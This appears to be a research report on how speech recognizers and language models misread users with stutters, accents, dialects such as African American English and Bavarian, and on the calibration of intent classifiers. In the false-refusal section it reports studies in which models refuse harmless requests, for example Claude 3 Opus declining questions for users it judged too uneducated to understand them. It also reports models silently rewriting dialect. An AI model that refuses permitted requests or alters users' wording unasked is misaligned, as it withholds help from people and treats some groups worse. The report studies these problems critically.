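Stuttering causes different errors because the speaker may pronounce every word clearly but not speak smoothly. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) lists five forms: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. Each can cause a recognizer to transcribe something the speaker did not mean. A block is a silence in the middle of a sentence, which a system may treat as the end of the sentence.

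The correct transcript of stuttered speech depends on what it will be used for. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) gives the example of a short recording that one recognizer transcribes as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". The second is closer to the sounds the person made and more useful to a speech therapist. A voice assistant needs the first, because the repeated words are not part of the request. Most studies judge recognizers by the intended words, which suits assistants, but a recognizer that scores well against a verbatim transcript could still pass a confusing command to the intent classifier.

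### Why the gaps arise

Speech recognizers learn from recordings, and the people they serve worst often contribute few of them. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022), Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon Alexa looked for groups whose speech their system handled badly. They didn't know individual customers' race or background, so they used ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to a single census category. For one such category, the recognizer's confidence was 11.7% below average. The category's 431 ZIP codes supplied less than 1% of the training data. People there asked for much the same things as everyone else, so differences in use did not explain the gap.

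Human transcribers also found this speech harder. Three people transcribed each recording independently, and all three disagreed on 26.2% of the recordings from these ZIP codes, compared with 16.9% elsewhere. A recognizer trained on those transcripts can learn the wrong words. Errors in the transcripts used to test it also make its measured accuracy less reliable, most of all for the people it already serves badly.

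Other causes lie in the sound itself. In Cohn and colleagues' recordings, people with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and the loudness, voice quality and amount of silence in a recording all helped predict how many words the recognizer would get wrong. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes engineering choices that seem neutral but can disadvantage some speakers. Telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Limits on pause length suit typical adult conversation, so a system may cut off someone who needs time to find a word and lose part of the request, even if it could have recognized every word.

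The way a model stores speech may contribute too. A speech model turns each recording into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions in that space carry information about what the person said and others about the person's voice. Shamsaie and Modarressi measured how much the two sets of directions overlap:

Λ = (1/m) × Σ_i cos² θ_i

Here, θ_i are the angles between the m main directions for meaning and the m main directions for voice. Λ ranges from 0, when the two sets are at right angles and a change of voice does not affect the meaning, to 1, when they coincide. In the ten open models, Λ was between 0.29 and 0.56.

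When the two overlap, a different voice can look to later components like different words. Shamsaie and Modarressi proved a version of this for a simple component that takes a weighted sum of the numbers. Let D be the difference between two groups' average results when both say the same things. On average, its square is at least:

ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

In this expression, δ is the distance between the two groups' voices, and ρ² is the share of the component's output that depends on the directions for meaning. The difference can therefore be zero only if the overlap is zero or the groups sound alike. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and Λ can't be measured inside a closed commercial model, so the result is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the accent gaps in those products.

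Names make all of these problems worse. A recognizer can often infer a common verb from the words around it, but those words help little with a surname or song title. Sekkat and colleagues add that music requests often mix languages, as when someone asks in English for a Spanish song. The speaker may not know how to pronounce the title, and the recognizer may not account for the change of language.

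### Remedies

Oversampling, which means including more recordings from an underserved group in the training data, is the most direct remedy. Dheram and colleagues raised the share of training recordings from the worst-served ZIP codes from 0.8% to 9%. They transcribed the added recordings with a stronger recognizer instead of paying people to do it. They also tried giving the recognizer they were training an extra input indicating each recording's ZIP code group.

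They measured the gap as the relative increase in word error rate for the underserved group and reported only relative changes. The table uses an assumed starting error rate of 10% for other customers to illustrate those changes.

| Training method | Other customers | Underserved group | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 15.6% | 56.3% |
| Oversampling | 10.2% | 14.8% | 46.2% |
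| Group as an extra input | 10.2% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Both | 10.2% | 14.2% | 40.0% |

Both methods helped, with little harm to other customers, but most of the gap remained. Combining them gave no further benefit, probably because a ZIP code doesn't reliably indicate how someone speaks. A classifier that sorted the added recordings by sound assigned only 40% of them to the underserved group.

Grouping people by voice avoids this problem. The Amazon team also sorted speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices and picked out the clusters where the recognizer had the lowest confidence. These clusters contained 10% of speakers, and their error rate was 65% higher than everyone else's. An operator could use this method without knowing anyone's race or address, although the team tested its remedies only on the ZIP-code groups.

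More training data can reduce errors, but it doesn't help all groups equally. Veliche and colleagues compared a Meta recognizer trained on about 30,000 hours of video with a larger one trained on more than 2 million hours. The raw error rate fell from 14.2% to 4.9% for Black speakers and from 6.3% to 4.0% for white speakers. But the gap by income widened in relative terms, because people earning over $100,000 gained the most. After adjusting the larger model's results for differences between individual speakers, the researchers estimated that the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice that for white speakers. This gap is much bigger than the one in the raw averages, so whether extra data has nearly solved the problem depends heavily on the method of analysis.

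Developers can also change a model after training it. Shamsaie and Modarressi built ORCA, a small add-on that learns to separate information about meaning, voice and expression, using equal amounts of speech from each synthetic voice. It cut Λ from 0.29 to 0.08 in one open model. On real recordings of international accents, the word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served, so the gap narrowed without anyone losing accuracy. Without the balanced sampling, Λ stayed low but much of the fairness improvement disappeared, so the choice of training data still mattered.

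*Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) makes a smaller change, shifting a model's internal values in a chosen layer to compensate for an accent. Doing this in the middle layers lowered the word error rate by around 5% for Hindi, Arabic and Spanish accents, but doing it in the final layers made recognition much worse. Like ORCA, the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed voice model usually doesn't have.

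Such a company can still change its instructions to the model or correct the transcript. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, telling GPT-4o to write down English speech word for word lowered its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped producing text in other languages. Similar instructions didn't reliably help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made them worse. *Re-Sonance* (2026) used a language model to correct transcripts of dysarthric Mandarin speech, which improved accuracy, but less so for people with severe dysarthria. A language model that fills in missing words is also guessing what the speaker meant, and a fluent wrong guess is harder to notice than a garbled transcript.

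## Whose wording is misread

A system can receive every word of a request correctly and still misread it, because people don't all use the same grammar. African American English, which more than 30 million people speak, is the best-studied example. It has consistent rules, some of which express meanings that Standard American English expresses differently or leaves out.

One grammatical rule of African American English is the habitual "be". De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, define it as an uninflected "be" that marks a habitual or repeated action, as in "he be walking to school". Suppose a user types "My sister be working late, so find us a night for dinner", meaning that she usually works late. If the assistant "corrects" this to "My sister is working late", the sentence seems to be about tonight.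 The assistant might suggest tomorrow, when she will probably be working late again.

Language models can recognize this grammar when asked to look for it. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of the dialect and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini whether each contained any of five grammatical features. Both models found every excerpt with a habitual "be", although only 14 of the 500 turns of conversation contained one. Their main error was reporting features that weren't there. With its reasoning mode off, Gemini was wrong in more than three quarters of the cases where it reported a missing verb ending, as in "when he come down here". A single linguist supplied the labels used to score the models, and no speakers of the dialect were available to check them. The test also told the models which features to look for, which a user's request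 does not do.

### A preference for Standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested what models do without a hint. The researchers collected 17,479 tweets in African American English and had a Gemini model translate them into Standard English. They then gave six open models the start of a message and compared how predictable two endings were to each model. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favored "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole collection, the standard endings were more predictable to all six models, even when the message began in the dialect. Results were more mixed when the researchers asked the models to choose an ending outright. Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect one 63.4% of the time.

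This preference concerns what models write, and it isn't always a misreading. "I'm going to stay in my room" has the right meaning, and some users may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used. But someone who asks a model to shorten a text message to a friend hasn't asked it to change how they sound. If the model does so without telling them, its output rests on an unstated assumption about what they want.

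The July study also included a test that is closer to intent classification. Each model labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers checked whether the label stayed the same in Standard English. A label could change because the translation had altered the meaning, so they had Gemini translate each standard version back into the dialect. They then calculated:

P(y_dialect = y_standard | y_dialect = y_back)

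Here, y_dialect, y_standard and y_back are a model's labels for the original tweet, its standard translation and its back-translation into dialect. The calculation includes only tweets that kept their label after back-translation and whose back-translation native speakers judged natural. The result ranged from 0.525 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.866 for Gemma 3, so 13% to 48% of these tweets got a different label in Standard English. A customer-service system that uses such labels to find complaints could treat the same complaint differently depending on the dialect it is written in.

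The highest figure probably overstates the effect of dialect. Across the full collection, Llama gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 27.8% of the time, which suggests its labels were unstable in general. The filter also can't catch every translation error, because Gemini could soften a tweet's tone in Standard English and restore it when translating back.

Multiple negation, as in "ain't nobody", produced the strongest preference for standard endings in every model. The researchers reduced this preference by shifting the models' internal values, much as others have done for accents. The models then chose the matching ending for a dialect message 18 to 24 percentage points more often and labeled sentiment more consistently.

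### The same questions in another dialect

Other studies test understanding with questions that have known answers. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, gave seven models exam questions and logic puzzles in Standard English, then the same questions converted to African American English. All seven did worse on the converted versions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

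| Subject | Standard English | Converted to African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% |

A language model converted the questions using eleven grammatical rules, and it may have changed the meaning of some. When the researchers converted the questions back, they measured 93.7% agreement in meaning with the originals. If this means that 6.3% of the questions had changed, and GPT-4 got all of those wrong as a result, conversion errors would explain about 6 points of its average 10.7-point drop on the exam questions. Native speakers rated the converter's output as realistic, but they judged a set of simple sentences separate from the exam questions.

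Machine conversion can also make the gap look too small. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), thirteen speakers of the dialect rewrote 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The average score across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. Converting the same problems with grammatical rules lowered scores less, even when the rules were applied as heavily as possible. The rules missed ordinary phrasing, such as "wrap it up" for "encode the answer". The human rewrites support Zhou and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls, but the size of the drop in machine-converted text is unreliable.

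Lin and colleagues describe some errors that would matter in an assistant. Phrases such as "half as much as he be runnin'" led models to confuse quantities. In a programming task, the instruction began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name. GPT-4o read this as a general statement rather than an instruction to use that name, so it lost the slot for the function's name.

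GPT-4o's overall score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and about four fifths of that drop came from the planning problems. Telling it to work step by step reduced the drop from 11.6 points to 4.3. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, lost only 2.6 points. Today's models reason much better than o1, so they may lose even less on problems like these.

Instructions also helped in the March 2025 study, where Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as an expert teacher and to take the dialect into account. A combination of such instructions cut the drop in its score from 10.7 points to 4.8 without lowering its score in Standard English. An operator can add such instructions for every user, but if it doesn't, the users who need them are unlikely to know what to write. Lin and colleagues found that having a model rephrase a problem in Standard English before answering also helped, but this made the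 answers longer and therefore more expensive, and it didn't close the gap.

### Intent errors in written dialect

A wrong answer to an exam question is only indirect evidence about intent. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (Artemova, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) measures intent and slot recognition directly. It focuses on German but also uses 118 grammatical rules to convert English requests into African American English, then tests six small models trained on Standard English on the converted requests.

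| Change to the English requests | Fall in intent accuracy | Fall in slot score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at a time, on average | 0.10 points | 9.87 points |
| All the rules together | 2.48 points | 49.37 points |

The models usually identified a request for a reminder, for example, but often got the details wrong. Slots are more fragile because a model has to find exactly where each detail begins and ends, and the rules add, remove and move words. Real speakers use several of these features, but seldom as many as the rules can fit into one sentence, so the two rows probably mark the extremes.

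No speaker of the dialect wrote these requests, and the models were far smaller than those in current assistants. None of the other studies discussed here counts intent errors in African American English text. It is therefore unknown how often current assistants misclassify the intent of requests that people write in the dialect.

Better evidence exists for Bavarian, a group of German dialects that people mostly speak but sometimes write. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) trained text classifiers on requests in standard German, then tested them on 361 requests in both standard German and human-translated Bavarian. The classifiers chose the right intent for 93.1% of the standard German requests and 59.7% of the Bavarian ones.

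Much of the difficulty comes from spelling. The standard German for "to call" is "anzurufen", but a Bavarian writer might use "ozumruafa", which may not appear in a model's training data. The gap was smaller on a second set of requests. The models tested were again small, and a large language model would probably recognize more of the spellings.

Blaschke and colleagues found that speech gave better results than text for Bavarian, and that models trained directly on audio did best. Some speech recognizers turned spoken Bavarian into something close to standard German, and text classifiers did better with those transcripts than with written Bavarian. This was also a silent correction, but it helped because it mostly changed the spelling and kept the words that indicated the intent. Changing a habitual "be" to "is", however, removes the habitual meaning. A system that converts dialect before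 classifying it therefore needs to preserve such distinctions, and keeping the original text alongside the converted version would help.

Training can also reduce errors in Bavarian. For *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), Krückl, Blaschke and Plank trained models on other Bavarian language tasks, such as finding names in text. Their best method raised intent accuracy by 5.1 points and the slot score by 8.4.

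### What the Bing audit found

In the dialect studies, two groups of requests have the same meaning and differ only in wording. Real groups of users also ask for different things, which makes it much harder to tell whether a system misreads one group more often. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, tried to solve this problem for Microsoft's Bing search engine. They analyzed 32 million results pages that Bing had shown to 4 million US users over two weeks in February 2016. Users had given their age and gender when they registered.

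The researchers couldn't ask people whether they were satisfied, so they used four measures of behavior:

- how often users rephrased a query
- how many results they clicked on
- how many of those results they stayed on for more than 30 seconds, which counted as a successful click
- an overall estimate of how useful the search had been

Men and women had almost the same results. Older users did much better than younger ones on all four measures. On a rescaled measure of successful clicks, users under 18 scored 0 and those aged 55 to 74 scored 0.31.

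But the groups also searched for different things. About 30% of older users' queries were navigational, meaning searches for a particular site, compared with 13% of younger users'. Navigational queries are easier to satisfy. Suppose Bing satisfies 90% of them and 60% of all other queries, whatever the user's age. It would then satisfy 69% of older users' queries (0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60%) and about 64% of younger users', a 5-point gap caused entirely by the difference in what the groups searched for.

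Mehrotra and colleagues used three methods to separate satisfaction from differences like these. The first, context matching, compared age groups only on navigational queries that every group had used at least ten times. It included only searches that returned the same first eight results and ended with a successful click on the result most people chose for that query. In the remaining 1.2 million results pages, most of the difference between age groups disappeared.

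The second method was a statistical model that could use a much wider range of queries. For each combination of age, gender and topic, it estimated how a measure of behavior changed as queries became harder:

E[Y] = f⁻¹(α + βX)

The model related each measure to the difficulty of the query, using a function suited to the type of measure, and allowed that relationship to vary. After the model accounted for topic and difficulty, older users still did slightly better, especially on hard queries. The model did not account for what the user wanted, so it treated two people who typed the same words with different aims as comparable.

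The third method compared pairs of searches for the same query by people from different groups. The researchers recorded one search as more satisfying only if the difference in behavior was too large for other causes to explain easily. They labelled 2.7 billion pairs this way, then estimated how likely a user from one age group was to be more satisfied than a user from another. Every estimate was close to 50%, with a slight advantage for older users.

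Even this small advantage may not reflect satisfaction. Someone who reads slowly can spend 30 seconds on a useless page, which then counts as a success. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a competing search engine and concluded that it probably came from unmeasured differences between users rather than from how well the search engines served them.

Context matching has a weakness as a test for misreading. The researchers kept only searches that ended with a successful click on the most popular result, which excluded everyone who wanted something else or gave up, the people Bing was most likely to have misread. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust the raw age gap, but Bing could still have misread one age group more often than another.

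### Children, second-language writers and people with dyslexia

None of the studies here measured how often a system assigns the wrong intent to text written by children or by people with dyslexia. People under 18 made up less than 1% of users in the Bing audit, which did not separate younger children from teenagers. The closest evidence on spelling comes from Lin and colleagues, who added random errors to problems in Standard English. The errors lowered models' scores, though the larger models' scores fell less than they did on dialect text that was equally unpredictable to those models. Dyslexic spelling isn't random, so it could lower scores by more or less than these errors did.

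Research on second-language writers has a similar gap. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short invented biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all now old models, were less accurate when the biography described a non-native English speaker. The wording of the questions never changed, so the drop in accuracy came from the description of the person. A second-language writer's actual sentences might cause more errors or fewer.

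### Harmless requests treated as harmful

A system can also mistake a harmless request for an attempt to do harm. Some operators use a separate classifier to detect dangerous requests before they reach the model, and developers also train models to refuse them. Both methods have to infer a person's purpose from the text. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen program uses a word that often appears in violent requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call the refusal of a safe request a "false refusal", which often happens because the request resembles an unsafe one or mentions a sensitive topic.

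Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter can refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so 91% of the requests it refuses are harmless.

Refusal rates vary widely between models and tasks. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 16 open models to judge logic, politeness and offensiveness. The average refusal rate was 1.4% for logic and 14.7% for offensiveness, where the texts could contain offensive language. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Google's newer Gemma 2 models, however, refused more often than the first Gemma models.

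Existing measurements of refusals by group use invented people rather than real users' requests. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues assigned language models different identities. Refusals were most common for Black (14.7%) and white (12.3%) personas and least common for able-bodied personas (4.2%). The choice of model and task mattered more than the identity, and the researchers suspect that earlier studies overestimated identity's effect. The high rate for white personas suggests that any mention of race can trigger a refusal.

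*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports bigger differences for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to answer a questionnaire about stigma as 627 invented people. It refused for 60.0% of those aged 15 to 18 but only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, and for 61.2% of those who had not finished high school. Most people aged 15 to 18 haven't finished high school, so these may be largely the same refusals, and it is unclear whether age or education explains them. The model was also refusing to play teenagers, which is different from refusing to help them.

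Two studies came closer to real use by describing the user instead of giving the model a role. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when given a biography of a user who was a non-native speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. For less-educated users from Iran or Russia, Claude refused questions on topics such as nuclear power and anatomy that it answered for other people. In other cases it refused on the grounds that the subject seemed too technical for someone with that background, not that it was dangerous. This is also a misreading, because the user had asked for an answer, not a judgment of whether they would understand it.

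In the more recent study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 to respond to the openings of Wikipedia sentences, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Some requests began with a sentence about the user, and changing "White" to "Black" in that sentence raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points. Qwen 3, the other model they tested, never refused.

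Haq and Saldías attribute the difference to safety training triggered by explicit mentions of race. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright, and the white biography produced more of those than any other version. The other 98% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. In many of these cases, Gemma may have misread the unfinished sentence as an incomplete request. The user's stated race still affected how often this happened, which is unfair whatever the cause. But relaxing a safety filter might not fix it.

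Gemma evaded 630 requests with the Black biography but only 116 when the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race. The researchers wrote that instruction with a language model's help, and it began with "Yo", so the lower count is a poor guide to how Gemma would respond to what speakers of the dialect write.

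## Why a wrong guess can carry high confidence

Many misreadings come with high confidence, partly because of how classifiers calculate it. They would do less harm if they always came with low confidence, because the system could then ask the user before acting.

A typical neural classifier first gives every intent on its list a raw score, which can be any number. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

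p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here, z_k is the score for intent k, and the sum covers every intent on the list. Suppose a classifier scores "cancel Thursday" at 4 for cancelling a meeting, 1 for cancelling a grocery delivery and 0 for switching off an alarm. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so cancelling a meeting gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%.

The probabilities add up to one over the known intents, which leaves nothing for the possibility that the user wants something else. If the user meant a dental appointment, the classifier still divides the full 100% among the meeting, the delivery and the alarm. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give the meeting 94%, even if scores that low mean all three intents fit badly. A confidence of 94% therefore means only that the meeting fits much better than the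 other listed intents.

Training can push confidence up further. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but less well calibrated. Training adjusts a network to give the correct label a high probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence in them can still improve its training score. It may then be just as confident about new examples that it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues found that the problem was worse in larger networks, though they did not claim to have proved the cause.

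### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(guess is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 guesses with a confidence of 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. Researchers usually summarize the departure from this ideal as the expected calibration error. They sort guesses into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

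ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of guesses in bin m, and n is the total number of guesses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 guesses, 600 have an average confidence of 95% but are right 85% of the time, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

A classifier can be poor even if its calibration error is low. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is close to zero, but an operator can't use its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of how well confidence separates them is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An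 AUROC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help to separate them, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Calibration does not remove ambiguity. If 60% of the people who type "cancel Thursday" mean the meeting, and the system has no other information about them, a perfectly calibrated classifier will choose the meeting with 60% confidence and be wrong four times in ten.

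### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the meeting's probability falls from 94% to 74%. If the threshold were 80%, the assistant would now ask instead of cancelling the meeting. Developers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities fit a set of labelled requests they kept out of training.

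Guo and colleagues found that this worked about as well as more complicated methods, or better. It cut the calibration error of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a program that sorted news articles by topic from 8.0% to 4.1%. A second news classifier, whose error was already below 1%, got very slightly worse.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, so the highest score stays the highest. It therefore changes how confident the classifier is in its guesses without correcting any wrong ones. The adjusted confidence is also not guaranteed to be accurate for new requests. Guo and colleagues assume that these resemble the labelled ones, but they may not when a company adds a product or starts serving different customers.

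If the labelled set contains no out-of-scope requests, any such request breaks the assumption. With a temperature of 2, the scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give the meeting 74%. Temperature scaling has lowered confidence equally for the good match and the bad one, so it hasn't helped to tell them apart.

### Detecting out-of-scope requests

In 2019, Larson and colleagues used their collection of 150 intents, now known as CLINC150, to compare three ways of detecting out-of-scope requests. They trained classifiers with "out of scope" as a 151st intent, rejected requests when the classifier's highest probability fell below a threshold, and put a separate filter before the classifier to decide whether each request was in scope.

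BERT, the most accurate classifier on ordinary requests, caught 40.3% of out-of-scope requests when it learned the extra intent from 100 examples, and 59.2% with 250. The threshold caught 52.3% without training on any out-of-scope examples. The separate filter caught at most 46.5% with BERT, even with 250 examples. An extra intent is hard to learn because out-of-scope requests have little in common except that they match none of the listed intents.

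Thresholds could also miss most out-of-scope requests. With the Rasa chatbot software, a confidence threshold caught 31.2% of these requests when there were 100 training examples per intent, but only 1.0% when there were 50. *DROID* (2025), which proposes a different detection method, describes the top softmax probability as brittle and sensitive to calibration.

Newer designs add a language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), a small classifier handles the requests it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model, which picks one of the likeliest intents or declares the request out of scope. This saves money, but the language model never receives out-of-scope requests that the classifier was confident about. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) tests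 language models both alone and combined with BERT, using a prompt that lists the intents and an explicit out-of-scope label. In the separate study discussed earlier, Rodrigues and Vas found that a language model caught more out-of-scope requests than a trained classifier but was less accurate on ordinary ones. For any method, the measured detection rate applies only to the kinds of out-of-scope request in the test, which won't include every kind that users make.

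### Sets of intents with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single best guess with a set of intents that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chatbots. The method works with any classifier that produces scores, even a badly calibrated one.

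Suppose an operator wants the set to contain the right intent 90% of the time and has 99 labelled requests that the classifier did not train on. For each request, the operator calculates one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct intent, so a high value means a large error. The operator then sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85. The set for any new request then includes every intent with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives the meeting 74%, the delivery 16% and the alarm 10%, the set contains the meeting and the delivery.

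The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 others, its own value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the values are put in order. The chance that it falls in the first 90 is therefore at least 90%, and in those cases the set includes the correct intent. In symbols, with Y as the correct intent, C(X) as the set for request X, and α as the accepted error rate:

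P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The chatbot acts if the set has one intent, asks the user to choose if it has a few, and asks the user to rephrase or hands the conversation over to a person if it has more than seven.

On a public collection of banking requests, den Hengst and colleagues aimed for 97% coverage and achieved 98%. The chatbot rejected 4% of requests as too ambiguous, and 73% of the rest produced a single intent. When it asked a question, it offered 2.8 options on average. Real requests to a Dutch bank were much harder. Even with a lower target of 90%, the chatbot rejected 11% of them, and only 25% of the rest produced a single intent.

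The 90% is an average over all requests. Accuracy can be lower when the set contains a single intent, which is when the chatbot acts without asking. Suppose 70 of 100 requests produce one intent and 30 produce several. If all 30 larger sets contain the right intent, the 10 permitted misses all fall among the other 70, and the chatbot acts wrongly on about 14% of those.

The guarantee also fails for out-of-scope requests, because a set of known intents can't contain an unknown one. A large set can serve as a warning that a request is out of scope, but den Hengst and colleagues found this unreliable. On CLINC150, the standard version had an F1 of only 0.07 for detecting out-of-scope requests. Tuning it on examples of such requests raised the score to 0.91, but the tuned settings would make the chatbot ask more questions, with more options in each.

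*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) extends the idea to an agent's choice of actions. Its method adjusts the cut-off as the agent works. It guarantees the target rate only in the long run, and only if the agent's behavior stabilizes, so it offers early users little protection.

### Getting a confidence from a language model

Language models write text instead of scoring a fixed list of intents, so developers have to get a confidence score some other way. They have three main options.

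The first method is to read the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, the words or parts of words it writes one at a time. This requires care when labels begin with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of the banking intents "card_arrived" and "card_declined". If a model gives "card" a probability of 95% and then "arrived" 55%, the whole label has a probability of 0.95 × 0.55, or 52%. A developer who read only the first token's probability would get 95%, although the model barely preferred one intent to the other. The paper solves this by arranging the labels as a tree and calculating the probability of each complete path.

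Repeated sampling estimates confidence without access to token probabilities. Grimbly asks a model the same question ten times, with some randomness, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence score. This takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times still gets a score of 100%.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for a probability below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for one above 0.9. Stated confidence is itself text that the model generates, and it tends to be too high. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average,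 most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A system that relies on stated confidence may therefore ask needless questions about simple requests and too few about difficult ones.

### Recent measurements for intents and tools

Dhar and colleagues measured calibration on three tasks that a front-end performs. They gave the models a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the prompt, and tested Gemini only on the last task. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points before any correction.

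| Task | Phi-4-mini | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the intent of a voice-assistant request | 21.2 | 17.2 | 10.7 | – |
| Choose a tool | 23.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | – |
| Decide whether to call a tool | 36.4 | 25.6 | 14.2 | 17.7 |

Three of the four models did worst at deciding whether to call a tool. The fourth, Gemini, attempted only one front-end task and did badly at it. An agent that is confident but wrong about whether to call a tool may act when it should have asked or declined. Giving the models examples similar to the request cut Phi's error on intents to 10.7 points, but its error on whether to call a tool fell only to 33.1.

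The examples in the prompt can also help correct the model's confidence. Their right answers are known, so they can be used to measure how often the model is right when its confidence is high. Dhar and colleagues trained a small separate model, CalibFormer, to predict from this record whether the next answer will be right. It reduced the error in Gemini's confidence about whether to call a tool from 17.7 to 4.7 points, compared with 7.4 for a temperature fitted to the same examples. For Phi, the fitted temperature did slightly better than CalibFormer, with an error of 11.6 points against 13.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model and the others are small, so these figures don't show how well calibrated today's best models are.

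*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models, without examples, on the same collection of voice-assistant requests and found large differences in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Among models that got more than half the intents right, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the best calibrated, with an error of 6.6 points and an accuracy of 62.4%. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct had an error of 76.8 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was at most 23.2%, because its average confidence can't have exceeded 100%.

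These figures are approximate, partly because the probability of a whole label depends on the label's length. Extra training to follow instructions, which most commercial models receive, made calibration worse in five of eight pairs of models and better in three. An operator therefore has to measure the calibration of the model it plans to use. Some of the errors may also come from the list of intents. The most common mistake for 21 of the models was to treat a request to play music as a question about music, and Ganesh and colleagues think these two categories may overlap.

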